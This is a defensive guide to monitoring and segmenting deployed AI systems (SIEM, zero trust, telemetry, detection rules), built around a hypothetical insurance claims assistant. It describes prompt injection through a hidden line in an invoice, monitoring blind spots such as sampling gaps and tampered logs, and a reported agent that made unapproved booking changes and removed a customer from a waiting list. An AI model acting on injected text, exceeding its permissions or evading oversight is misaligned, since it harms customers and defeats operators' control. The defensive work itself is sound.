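# Monitoring and Segmenting Deployed AI Systems: SIEM, Zero Trust and Cell-Level Security

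## What are these controls, and what do they protect in a deployed AI system?

An organisation that runs an AI model in production has to monitor what the model does and limit the damage when something goes wrong. It can do both with tools that security teams already use for ordinary software: central collection of activity records, checks on every access request, networks divided into small segments, and limits on who can read which data. Here, a deployed AI system means a model in production together with its gateway, document store, tools, credentials and underlying machines. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions in several steps on someone's behalf.

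How far the older tools carry over to AI systems is not fully settled. In the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), seven security agencies from five countries wrote that "AI systems are software systems". Six of the seven concluded in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) that agents bring risks that "extend beyond those associated with traditional software", as quoted by the trade association ASIS International. Both statements can be true, because an agent runs on servers with passwords and network ports like other software but also does things that traditional software does not.

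### A claims assistant, one request at a time

A hypothetical insurer gives its claims handlers, the employees who assess and settle claims, an AI assistant that takes requests in plain English. One handler asks it, "What is holding up claim 4417, and can you write to the customer about it?"

1. The message goes from the handler's browser to the gateway, the program at the front of the system. The gateway confirms who the handler is, attaches that identity to the request, and from then on carries every message between the other parts.
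2. The gateway searches the document index, which holds policy wordings, letters and the paperwork that customers send in. The search returns three passages, one of them from a repair shop's invoice. Fetching text like this and placing it in the model's input before it answers is retrieval.
3. The gateway joins the question, the passages and the insurer's standing instructions into one block of text and sends it to the model server, the machine that runs the model. At start-up that server loaded the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from a separate weight store.
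4. The model's first output is a request to look up claim 4417, and no answer yet. The gateway runs the query against the claims database and feeds the result back: the customer's name, the sum claimed, a bank account, a note about a neck injury, a fraud score.
5. On the second pass the output names the email tool, with an address and a draft explaining that the insurer still needs another repair estimate. The tool sends the message. Traffic that leaves the organisation, or leaves one compartment of its network, is egress, and in this request the email is the only thing that leaves the company.
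6. The third pass produces a plain reply for the handler.

The one-line question triggered a document search, a database query, an outgoing email and three runs of the model. Each step uses a credential, because the database and the email tool reject requests from programs that cannot identify themselves. A workload identity is a verifiable identity that an organisation issues to a running program rather than to a person. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the 2026 guidance, lists much the same parts for every agent in a system: a model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data, memory and an output stream. The insurer's assistant has all of these except memory, since it starts each conversation afresh.

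### What each control is for

Every program in that walk can emit records of its own activity, or telemetry. A record of one thing that happened, such as a login or a tool call, is an event. Security information and event management, or SIEM, is software that collects events from many sources, puts them in one format, correlates them and raises alerts. It helps the security team establish what happened. An alert is a notice that one or more events match a detection and need a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) explains in its guidance for practitioners that a well-configured SIEM picks out unusual activity by comparing the records with a baseline of business as usual. Correlation matters for the claims assistant because its events come from separate programs. Database queries and emails are each normal, but if three hundred queries in a minute are followed by an email to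 an address that nobody at the insurer has used before, an analyst would want to see those events together.

Continuous monitoring is the broader practice of observing both a system's activity and whether its security controls still work. Suppose the claims database stops sending its records on Tuesday because someone changed a setting. A lack of alerts on Wednesday is then no evidence that the database is safe, and a team that only waits for alerts will not discover that the records have stopped.

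Zero trust governs who may act. The older design put a firewall between the internet and the office network, and a person or program that got past it could usually reach much of the network. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US government's standard text on the subject, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) instead assume that an attacker is already on the network. Under zero trust, network location grants no access, and the organisation checks every request against policy. The idea goes back at least to 2004, when an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against relying on the perimeter. John Kindervag later coined the name while at the research firm Forrester. The 2020 text has no chapter on AI agents, but its definition of who can make a request includes applications and other non-human entities, so it covers the claims assistant.

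Rose and colleagues illustrate the older habit with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it, so the only remedy is to make the area behind it as small as possible. If the insurer checks identity only at the gateway, its model server, index, database and email tool all sit in one large boarding area. Rose and colleagues limit their principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, because a company cannot impose internal policy on anonymous members of the public. If the insurer opened the assistant to policyholders, it could apply some of the checks to registered customers but few of them to anonymous visitors.

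A segment is a group of workloads whose traffic to everything outside the group is restricted. The weight store needs to connect to the model server and hardly anything else, so it can sit in its own segment, where a compromised email tool can't reach it. In an interview with BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, Sreenivasulu Gajula, an engineer at the financial firm Fidelity, argues that segmentation should contain risk and should never serve as evidence that a request is legitimate. People sometimes do use it that way, trusting traffic because it comes from the right segment.

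Horizontal segregation here means separating peers on the same layer, such as two customers of one hosted service, two agents, or two runs of the same agent. Nothing from the handler's conversation about claim 4417 should carry over into the next handler's conversation. Vertical segregation means separating layers, such as the user interface, the model server, the data store, the host machine and the control plane (the part from which administrators configure everything else). A fault in the chat page should not let anyone reconfigure the model server. "Horizontal" and "vertical" have no fixed standard meaning in this setting. Security writers often use the words for privilege escalation, where a horizontal move takes over the rights of a similar account and a vertical move gains the rights of a more powerful one.

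Cell-level security controls who can read each value in the data, whereas many systems grant access to whole tables or rows. Each value carries its own label, and readers receive only the values their authorisations cover. In the row for claim 4417, the insurer might label the repair estimate for any claims handler, the injury note for staff with medical clearance and the fraud score for investigators. The handler who asked about the delay then gets the row without the injury note or the fraud score. A model working on that handler's behalf gets the same values, so the fraud score never enters its input and the model cannot repeat it in an email.

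### Four threats

The 2026 guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups by type of weakness: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Sorting them by source is more helpful for choosing controls. A problem may start with an outside intruder, an insider, or hostile text in the agent's input, or it may involve no attacker at all.

An outside intruder has to get into a system and then move from one part of it to another. The intruder might get in through a reused password or an unpatched library on the model server. Patches, firewalls and short-lived credentials work against these attacks as they do in any system. Moving between parts of a system is called lateral movement. Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, and segments exist largely to stop it. An AI system changes the problem partly by adding more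 places to attack. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that every component of an agent widens the attack surface, and the insurer's old claims screen had no document index, model server or weight store to attack.

Intruders have also become faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contends in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) that frontier AI has cut the time between a vulnerability and a working exploit from months to hours. Anthropic sells a security product, so its figure deserves some caution, but the trend is consistent with a report from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) that attackers build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and tool development. A defence that depends on an analyst reviewing alerts after the weekend looks weak against attacks this fast.

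Insiders can misuse logins they already have, as when a handler looks up a neighbour's injury claim or an engineer copies the model's weights before leaving for a new job. For decades, employers have dealt with this by giving people only the access their work requires and recording what they do with it. Both measures still work if the assistant's requests carry the identity of the person behind them. But a program often connects through a single account of its own with broad rights. Gajula warned BCS that a model behind such an account can combine access that no individual user should have, though he notes that his production experience is with secure application integrations, not autonomous agents. At the insurer, a motor-claims handler who cannot open medical notes on the old screen could ask the assistant for them. The assistant's account can open them because other handlers need them,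 and the database records only that the assistant made a query.

The model may refuse, but a refusal is a poor substitute for a permission check such as a label on the database cell, which gives the same result every time. SocietyByte's *Co-working with LLMs* (2026) contrasts classical software, which is largely rule-based and deterministic, with language models, which are probabilistic by design. In practice, a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and the handler who gets a refusal can rephrase and try again. If the insurer tests the assistant with forty forbidden questions and it refuses them all, that is decent evidence only about those forty wordings on that day.

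An attacker who uses hostile text doesn't need an account. The repair shop's invoice in step 2 could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling the assistant to send other customers' bank details to an outside address. The gateway would place that line in the same block of text as the insurer's own instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can treat commands and data differently. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks there may never be a complete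 fix, and he advises wariness of any product that claims to stop the attack outright.

David C instead recommends surrounding the model with ordinary, non-AI safeguards: fixed limits on what the system can do once someone has fooled it. He likes a rule that came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would give the claims assistant only a repair shop's rights while the invoice is in its input. The assistant would lose access to the claims database and email, though the insurer bought it mainly to read outsiders' paperwork and then act on it. In practice, the insurer would have to choose which rights to withdraw. Monitoring also helps, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, and a SIEM can catch the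 failed tool calls along the way.

The last threat involves no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant achieved what its user wanted, but it made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also began with agents working on an assigned task, but on a far larger scale.

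Traditional access controls will not, as Anthropic maintains, prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions, but they can limit how wide those permissions are. A booking system that let each customer's software change only that customer's own entries would have blocked the removal from the waiting list, whatever led the agent to attempt it. The harder cases are those where the task requires the permission. The claims assistant must be able to email customers, and any access rule that allows a helpful email also allows one that promises a payment the insurer does not owe. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, a supplier's announcement from early 2026, groups together agents that are "overprivileged, manipulated, or misaligned". Tighter permissions fix the first problem and limit the damage from the other two.

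The harder cases get worse when an assistant acts at machine speed. A handler who misreads a rule gets one claim wrong, and a colleague may notice. An assistant told to clear the backlog can make the same mistake on every open claim in a morning. In ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French and German cyber agencies recommend human supervision for critical decisions. Nobody can approve every lookup, so the difficulty is deciding which decisions are critical. The insurer might have a handler confirm each payment and each email to a new address, but let policy alone authorize database queries, up to an hourly limit.

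## What should a deployed AI system record?

A SIEM can only correlate events it receives, and many useful events aren't recorded until someone turns on logging for them. The insurer's claims assistant could emit seven kinds of telemetry, ranging from conversation text to operating system activity. They overlap a good deal, but each covers some attack or failure that the other six would miss or leave unexplained.

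### Seven sources of telemetry

The most obvious thing to record is the text that enters and leaves the model. An insurer's assistant might wrongly tell a claims handler that a policy excludes storm damage, and the handler might then reject the claim. If the model called no tool and nothing odd crossed the network, only the stored reply would show the mistake. Token counts are useful even without the text itself. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel points out that a sudden jump in them can mean a large hidden prompt or too much material from the document store.

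For retrieval, the insurer needs the search query, the identifiers of the documents returned and their relevance scores. A fraudster could send in a letter worded to rank first for a common question. The stored prompt would contain the passage, but the retrieval record ties it to a particular document, and a search for that document's identifier finds every other session that received it. The identifier is of little use if somebody has since edited the document, so the insurer should also record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change, to reveal any edits.

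A deployed AI system should record its tool calls with their arguments, because it acts through those calls. The claims assistant could tell the handler that it has written to the customer when it has actually sent the customer's bank details to a stranger. Network records would show an ordinary connection to the mail server in either case, and only the arguments of the email call contain both the recipient and the message. Refused calls are also worth recording, as is how each call was approved. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the software company Elastic collects records from Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, which emits a separate event showing whether a person or an automatic rule approved each tool call.

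Identity records show who used which credential, from where, and whether the check succeeded. If an intruder copies the email tool's credential and uses it from another machine, the gateway has no record because it was bypassed, but the email service's sign-in log shows the same credential used in two places. That log should identify the credential without containing the secret, and it should name every person and agent in the chain of delegation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent. Existing policy engines typically keep only the most recent caller. The log should also preserve the order of steps because, as Tallam notes, actions that are individually permitted can together amount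 to a leak.

A network flow record lists the two machines, the port, the times and the number of bytes, but not the content. It is good evidence of stolen weights because weights are large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. A compromised model server would probably not log that it was sending 140 GB to an unfamiliar address at night, but a firewall between the two machines would still count the bytes.

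Host and kernel events come from the operating system and its core, the kernel, and include programs starting, files opening and accounts gaining rights. They can reveal a malicious library on the model server that reads a credential file and starts a command shell. Tool-call logs would miss this, as would network logs until the library connected to something. But host events reveal little about purpose. In Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026), Justin D'Souza, chief executive of Asymptote Labs, argues that existing security tools for individual machines miss what an agent is trying to do and how its actions fit the user's task. His company makes telemetry software for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the gap he describes is real. A host record can show that a program deleted a folder without showing which request led to the deletion.

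The last source is the log of changes to settings, weights and permissions. Someone could delete the line in the assistant's standing instructions that requires a handler to confirm any email to a new address before it is sent. Every later event would look normal, because the assistant would be following its instructions. Each entry in the log should give the old value, the new value and the name of the person responsible. For weights, it should also include a hash of the file, since a swapped file can keep the old name. The same log would show why the claims database stopped sending records on that Tuesday.

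### How a trace identifier connects the steps

Two handlers can query the claims database within the same second, and the database records the assistant's account both times. Tracing separates them with a random identifier. When the message about claim 4417 arrives, the gateway generates a number so long that it will in practice never repeat (16 bytes in W3C Trace Context, a common web standard) and sends it along with every call it makes. Each step also gets an identifier of its own and carries the identifier of the step that caused it. The record of one step, with its start and end times, is a span. The whole request then looks like this:

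```
trace 9f2c…6a35
  request from handler 208       10:14:05
    search document index        10:14:05
    model run 1                  10:14:05
    query claims database        10:14:07
    model run 2                  10:14:08
    send email                   10:14:11
    model run 3                  10:14:12
```

An analyst who starts from a suspicious email can look up its trace and find the handler, the repair shop's invoice and the database query in one search.

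This works only if every program passes the identifier on. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs emit telemetry, has draft rules for passing it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that not every MCP implementation follows them yet. Databases also often drop the identifier, though the insurer can write it into a comment on each query. Kernel events usually have no identifier, so the analyst has to match them by machine, process number and time.

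A trace also ends with its request. If the customer answers the email two days later and the answer starts another run, that run has a new trace, and only the claim number or a conversation identifier connects the two traces. The gateway should discard any trace identifier from outside the company, because an attacker could otherwise use one to record their activity under somebody else's request.

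### Two standards, one still a draft

OpenTelemetry covers how programs emit records, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers how security tools store and exchange them. The insurer would probably use both, with a translation step between the gateway and the SIEM.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for model calls, retrieval and tool calls. It requires the operation name and provider for every model call, and recommends token counts and the name of the model that answered. The full input and output are opt-in, as are the text of a retrieval query, the list of documents returned, and the arguments and results of a tool call. A developer who accepts the defaults can therefore see that an assistant called the email tool at 10:14, but not whom it emailed.

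These conventions have "Development" status, so they can still change. OpenTelemetry has moved them out of its main documentation, where a notice titled *Moved* now points to a separate repository. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August 2026. The transition rule matters more to the insurer than the move does, because existing libraries keep emitting their older field names unless a developer switches them over. Two programs in one company can therefore record the same operation under different field names, and a search for one set of names will miss records that use the other.

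OCSF is more settled, although its coverage of AI is new. *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, from the cloud company AWS, reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile called `ai_operation`. A profile is a group of extra fields that can attach to existing types of event. AWS announced OCSF with Splunk in 2022, so it is likely to favour the schema, but the schema is public. Tenzir, a security-data company that publishes the schema field by field, lists the model's provider, name, version and identifier in one half of the profile, and the session, token counts and a role, such as user, assistant, tool or retriever, in the other. Neither half has a field for the text of a prompt.

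lmodel's *Class*, a version of the schema for developers, lists the profile under three types of event: API activity, datastore activity and process activity. The profile doesn't cover logins or network flows, so the SIEM has to connect those to a model by other means. AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together to combine the two kinds of data.

### One complete event

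The event below records the query for claim 4417. Its layout follows the sample events in *AOS tracing with OCSF*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that produces security guidance for developers. It also includes the fields of the `ai_operation` profile. The insurer defined the fields under `unmapped`.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `category_uid`, `class_uid` | 6, 6003 | Application activity, and within it API activity |
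| `activity_id` | 2 | A read |
| `type_uid` | 600302 | The class times 100, plus the activity |
| `time` | 1791281647312 | Milliseconds since the start of 1970, here 10:14:07 UTC on 6 October 2026 |
| `severity_id`, `status_id` | 1, 1 | Informational, successful |
| `metadata.version`, `metadata.profiles` | 1.8.0, `ai_operation` | The schema version and profile in use |
| `metadata.product.name` | claims-gateway | The program that wrote the event |
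| `actor.user.uid`, `actor.user.type` | claims-assistant, AI Agent | The account that made the call |
| `actor.session.uid` | session-88213 | The handler's conversation |
| `api.service.name`, `api.operation` | claims-db, claim.lookup | The tool and the function within it |
| `src_endpoint.hostname` | gateway.internal | The machine that sent the query |
| `dst_endpoint.hostname`, `dst_endpoint.port` | claims-db.internal, 5432 | The machine and port that received it |
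| `ai_model.ai_provider`, `ai_model.name`, `ai_model.version` | Internal, claims-model, 3.2 | The model that asked for the lookup |
| `message_context.service.name`, `message_context.ai_role_id` | claims-assistant, 3 | The AI service, and the code for a tool |
| `trace.uid` | 9f2c4e7ab1d05836c4e1720fd98b6a35 | The whole request |
| `trace.span.uid` | 3d7a90be51c2f864 | This step |
| `unmapped.on_behalf_of` | handler-208 | The person whose request this is |
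| `unmapped.credential_id` | cred-5519 | The credential, without its secret |
| `unmapped.tool_call.arguments` | claim_id: 4417 | What the model asked for |
| `unmapped.tool_call.result_ref` | store/88213/4 | Where the result sits, in separate storage |
| `unmapped.tool_call.result_hash` | b41e…07c9 | A fingerprint of that result |

OWASP's samples list the agent as the acting user and have no field for the person it acts for. The insurer adds `on_behalf_of` because a search for everything handler 208 did would otherwise miss this query. The samples also include a `reasoning` field, with text such as "User requested customer information". This text may help an analyst follow a run, but if the model wrote it, it is weak evidence, because a model acting on hostile text can still give an innocent explanation.

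The command-line program in pkg.go.dev's *OCSF Toolkit* (2026) validates a single event against the schema, which makes layout mistakes easy to catch before the event reaches the SIEM.

### Volume and sampling

The question about claim 4417 led to six steps, three of them model runs, and two such requests make a session of 12 steps. With some room for longer arguments, 4 kB a step is a fair allowance. If the insurer is large and has 200,000 sessions a day, the arithmetic is:

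200,000 × 12 × 4 kB = 9.6 GB a day

9.6 GB × 180 days ≈ 1.7 TB

That fits on one ordinary disk, and the average rate is only 28 events a second. The 180-day retention period is an assumption, though some laws set a minimum. Storing full inputs takes more space. Half of this assistant's steps are model runs, so at 40 kB for each of those and 4 kB for each other step, the total is 52.8 GB a day, or 9.5 TB over 180 days. If every step took 40 kB, it would be 96 GB a day, or about 17 TB. Much of the stored input is repeated, because each model run receives the earlier text again along with whatever is new.

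Indexing data in a SIEM so that analysts can search it quickly costs more than storing it on disk. According to Help Net Security's *Imply Lumi connects SIEM tools and AI agents to more security data*, this cost leaves security teams with hard choices about what to keep and for how long. The article describes a product for this problem, but the product's approach, cheap bulk storage with search capacity added on demand, suits prompt text well because analysts will read only a small part of it.

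Another way to save money is to keep only a sample of the records. One session in a hundred is enough to measure how fast the assistant responds, but too few for security, because an attack confined to one session has a 99% chance of leaving no record. If the attacker needs 20 sessions, the chance of keeping at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and it takes 69 sessions to reach 50%. Sampling individual steps is worse. If the insurer keeps each step with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping a complete 12-step session is one in a trillion.

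More selective sampling helps somewhat. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a program should supply at the start of a span so that a sampler can use them, and for a tool call the only field listed is the operation name. A sampler that decides then can keep every tool call, but it can't keep a larger share of the failed ones because the calls haven't run yet. Waiting until the request has finished allows better rules, such as keeping every trace that includes a refused call, but the system must hold all traces in memory until they end, and it still discards any attack that the rules did not anticipate. The insurer does better to keep the 4 kB record of every step and sample only the text.

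### Personal data in the logs

A data protection officer at the insurer would object to much of this. Prompts about injury claims contain diagnoses, bank accounts and family circumstances. A log that stores every tool result also becomes a second copy of the claims database, without the labels that stop most staff from seeing the fraud score.

OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Niemi reports that Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns on logging for them, while Anthropic's desktop assistant Cowork includes full details automatically. Agent Beacon, the software from D'Souza's company, records everything by default but can be set to omit or redact content.

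Redaction removes sensitive values before storage. A program can recognise a bank account number by its format, but it is likely to miss an identifying description such as "the headteacher who lives opposite the church". Redaction can also destroy evidence. If every email address is blanked, nobody can see that the assistant wrote to a stranger. A keyed hash is a reasonable compromise. It replaces each address with a consistent code that nobody can work out without the key. An analyst could then see that forty emails went to one new recipient without learning who that was.

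When the volume or sensitivity of content is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span, as the sample event does with `result_ref`. NewReleases' *github open-telemetry/opentelemetry-python-contrib opentelemetry-util-genai==0.1b0* announces a Python component that uploads content to one of several storage systems. Most analysts would then work from the events alone. Reading the stored content could require a case number and a colleague's approval, and the store would log each access.

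Split storage also lets the insurer delete the text after, say, 30 days and keep the events for 180. Investigators who start on day 60 then won't have the text. Any detection that depends on the text, such as a search for known injection phrases, has to run inside the restricted store or before the text gets there.

### Records an intruder cannot rewrite

A program under an intruder's control can stop sending records, delete old ones or invent new ones. The main defence is to collect evidence at points the program doesn't control. If an intruder takes over the email tool, the gateway still records each call and the mail server still records each message. If the gateway recorded three calls and the mail server recorded 300 messages, the mismatch would be strong evidence that the tool had been compromised. The gateway is the weak point of the insurer's design because every message between the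 parts passes through it, so the database and the mail server should send their records straight to the SIEM.

The records need storage that allows additions but prevents changes and deletions, even by the account that wrote them. Numbering the events helps reveal any lost on the way to storage. Claude Code's events carry a sequence number, so if event 45 follows event 41, three are missing. In a hash chain, each record includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the link to the next. An intruder could still delete the newest records or rebuild the chain from the altered record onward undetected, unless another system holds a copy of the latest hash.

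Tallam treats tamper-evident records as a core part of an agent system and traces the idea to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, whose design principles include compromise recording. Under this principle, a system that cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. The tamper evidence worked as designed in Tallam's reference implementation, but the test covered only the core of a policy engine. Tallam leaves a full evaluation with a live agent to later work.

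Append-only storage protects records from later changes, but a record can be false when it is written. For example, a compromised model server can report that it loaded the approved weights when it did not. Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem. A protected part of the processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the software can't access. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed TRACE, a standard for such evidence, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes it as meant to supply hardware-attested evidence of how AI agents run and of their compliance. Attestation could give the insurer good grounds to believe that the approved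 software started on the approved machine, but it could not show whether that software then followed an instruction hidden in a repair shop's invoice.

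## How does a SIEM turn records into alerts?

The insurer's assistant takes about 2.4 million steps a day, and the security team can closely review perhaps a few dozen items in that time. A SIEM uses seven stages to narrow the records of those steps down to a number the team can handle. It collects the records, parses them, normalises them, enriches them with facts about people and machines, correlates them, scores the matches and opens a case.

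### From a raw record to a case

Collection moves each record off the machine that wrote it. When the assistant emails the customer about claim 4417, the mail server forwards a line like this:

```
Oct  6 11:14:11 mail02 relay[3311]: from=claims-assistant rcpt=jo@mossfamily.example size=2841 status=sent
```

Parsing splits the line into fields: a time, a machine, a sender, a recipient, a size and a result. Each parser is written for one layout, so a software update that moves a field can leave the SIEM with blank values and no error message.

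Normalisation gives fields from different products the same names and units. The mail server records local time, an hour ahead of the UTC time in the gateway's records. Without a correction, the email sent four seconds after the database query appears to have been sent an hour after it, and a rule that looks for the two within five minutes never fires. The same field name can also mean different things in different products. Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* gives the example of `src`, which can mean the sender of the data, the host that opened the connection, or some other internal host.

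Enrichment adds context that the record lacks. The SIEM can look up handler 208's role, team and shift, and check whether anyone at the insurer has written to the recipient's domain before. Programs are harder to look up. Employers update the staff directory when people join, move or leave, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that service accounts, keys and agents are created outside that process. If an account called claims-assistant-test2 reads 900 claims, an analyst can't judge the alert without knowing who created the account and why.

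In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. When he removed the inventory, a lookup table that linked people to their devices, the software treated a person's account and laptop as unrelated, and false positives rose by 64%.

Correlation joins events that share a key, such as a session identifier, within a time window. The mail server's line has no session identifier, so the SIEM has to match it to the gateway's record of the same email by recipient and time. According to *ARuleCon* (2026), a paper on moving rules between SIEMs, products handle windows and event order differently, so the same rule can behave differently after a move. One product might group events into fixed blocks, such as 10:10 to 10:15, and another might look back five minutes from each email. Only the second would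 match a query at 10:14:58 with an email at 10:15:03.

Scoring decides which matches deserve an analyst's time. In Canale's preferred scheme, each match has a weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the match's own score between 0 and 1 and f is how many times a day that rule fires. The weight then raises the risk r of the account or session concerned:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose a session matches one rule with a score of 0.9 that fires five times a day, and another with a score of 0.6 that fires ten times a day. Discounting the scores for how often the rules fire gives weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the combined risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Canale raises an alert at 0.7, so the two matches together trigger one, though neither would alone. If the first rule fired 90 times a day, its weight would drop to 0.09. Discounting noisy rules this heavily produced 30 false positives a day, compared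 with 290 under a milder discount, and the share of attacks found stayed at 62%. The risk also halves every six hours. A half-life of 24 hours produced 120 false positives a day, compared with about 10 for a half-life of one hour.

The last stage groups related alerts into a case. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a finance analyst who loses a password to a phishing email. Within minutes, the security tools raise separate alerts for a suspicious script, odd authentication, signs of password theft and a connection to a database server the analyst had never used. With conventional tools, a person has to work out that these alerts belong to one intrusion. Automatic grouping helps but is still rough. Canale's most sensitive method, which passes some of an account's risk on to the people and machines linked to it, produced 4.3 groups of alerts for every attack it found.

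### Three detections for the claims assistant

A fixed rule describes something that the insurer has decided in advance is suspicious:

```
WHEN  claims-assistant sends an email
AND   nobody at the insurer has written to that domain before
AND   the same session read a medical record in the last 5 minutes
THEN  alert "medical data may have left", severity high
```

The insurer keeps query results in separate storage, so the SIEM cannot detect that a lookup returned medical data unless the gateway flags it in the event. The rule also has to take earlier events into account. Sigma, a generic rule format that many SIEMs can import, mainly matches patterns within single events, according to *RulePilot* (2025), so the insurer would probably write this rule in its SIEM's own language.

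The harmless request about claim 4417 would trigger this rule, because the lookup returned a note about a neck injury and four seconds later the assistant emailed a customer who uses a family domain. A fourth condition, that the recipient is not the address on file for the claim, would prevent that false alarm. The rule would still miss medical data sent to a domain the insurer already writes to. This is the usual weakness of fixed rules, since they detect only the cases their writers described.

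A threshold counts something and sets a limit:

```
FOR EACH session
  count the different claims it has read in the last 60 minutes
IF    the count is over 40
THEN  alert "unusual number of claims", severity medium
```

The insurer should base the limit of 40 on past sessions and on how many alerts its team can handle. If one session in 1,000 exceeds the limit, the insurer's 200,000 daily sessions will produce 200 alerts. A team that can handle only ten a day needs a limit that one session in 20,000 exceeds. A second count, per handler per day, would detect theft spread over many sessions.

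Using the same alert limit at all hours is crude. Canale's pipelines at first missed 39 cases of bulk copying that showed up in only one log. He then added counts that learned what was normal for each account, table and hour of the day, and these found 29 of the 39 with no extra false positives. Versions that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups. He designed the fix after seeing the missed cases, so the result overstates how well it would work on new ones, but ignoring the hour would trigger alerts on backups in most companies.

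A behavioural baseline learns what is normal for the agent and flags departures from it:

```
FOR EACH combination of task type, model version and instructions version
  normal = which tools the agent uses, how often and in what order,
           over the last 14 days
FOR EACH new session
  IF  it uses tools in an order that normal does not contain   -> alert
  IF  its mix of tools is further from normal than the limit   -> alert
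```

The task type matters because an assistant that answers complaints will send more email than one that checks policy wordings. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, keeps a separate baseline for each goal and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the current mix of actions is from it. The divergence is 0 when two mixes are identical and 1 (using base-2 logarithms) when they have nothing in common. Suppose that for questions about delays the assistant normally makes 50% database lookups, 30% document searches and 20% emails, and one day the shares are 50%, 10% and 40%. The share of emails has doubled, but the divergence is only about 0.06. A sensible limit is hard to guess on this scale, so it has to be set from data.

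MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Tagging each detection with the matching ATLAS technique shows a team which techniques it has no detection for. The email rule matches Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, and the record count matches Data from AI Services. The baseline matches no single technique because it reacts to changes from any cause, though LLM Prompt Injection is a likely cause. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) mentions two more ATLAS techniques, Discover AI Agent Configuration and Modify AI Agent Configuration, because many agents keep their settings in files on the user's machine. An alert on any unapproved edit to the assistant's standing instructions would cover Modify AI Agent Configuration.

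A full set of tags is weak evidence of protection. In Canale's simulation, rules tuned with knowledge of sixteen attack types detected 85% of those attacks, but 22% of attacks from ten types he wrote afterwards.

### Why an agent needs its own kind of baseline

Baselines for staff are an old idea, and *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a typical design. The SIEM tracks each person's login rate and download volume over a sliding window, compares them with others in the same role, and lowers the risk score when their behaviour is regular. Each of these choices causes problems when applied to the claims assistant.

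The assistant uses one account at all hours, so login rates reveal little. Its download volume combines the whole claims department's work, so a single session that reads 500 extra claims doesn't stand out. Comparison with peers fails because every copy of the assistant runs the same model on the same instructions, and a hostile document in the index could change all the copies at once. Regular activity isn't evidence of safety either, because a program that reads one claim every ten seconds all night could be running an approved report or stealing the database.

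Agents also vary in harmless ways that people mostly don't. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital triage agent with a patient who reports both pain and psychological distress. The agent can acceptably consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The detector therefore learns which steps are interchangeable before it judges a sequence. For the insurer, the practical answer is to build the baseline on sessions of one task type and keep a second baseline for each handler the assistant acts for.

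Staff baselines also become less reliable when employees bring in their own agents. A handler who installs one on a laptop will seem to open files at machine speed under a human login. Behaviour alone doesn't show what caused the change. Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one Windows workstation and ran each five times. Some of the harmless workloads did the same things as an agent but connected to a service with no AI behind it. Two rules based purely on behaviour flagged all of these. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks which remote service a program connects to, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs, although it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test is too small to rank products, but it suggests that a SIEM should identify a program before assessing its behaviour.

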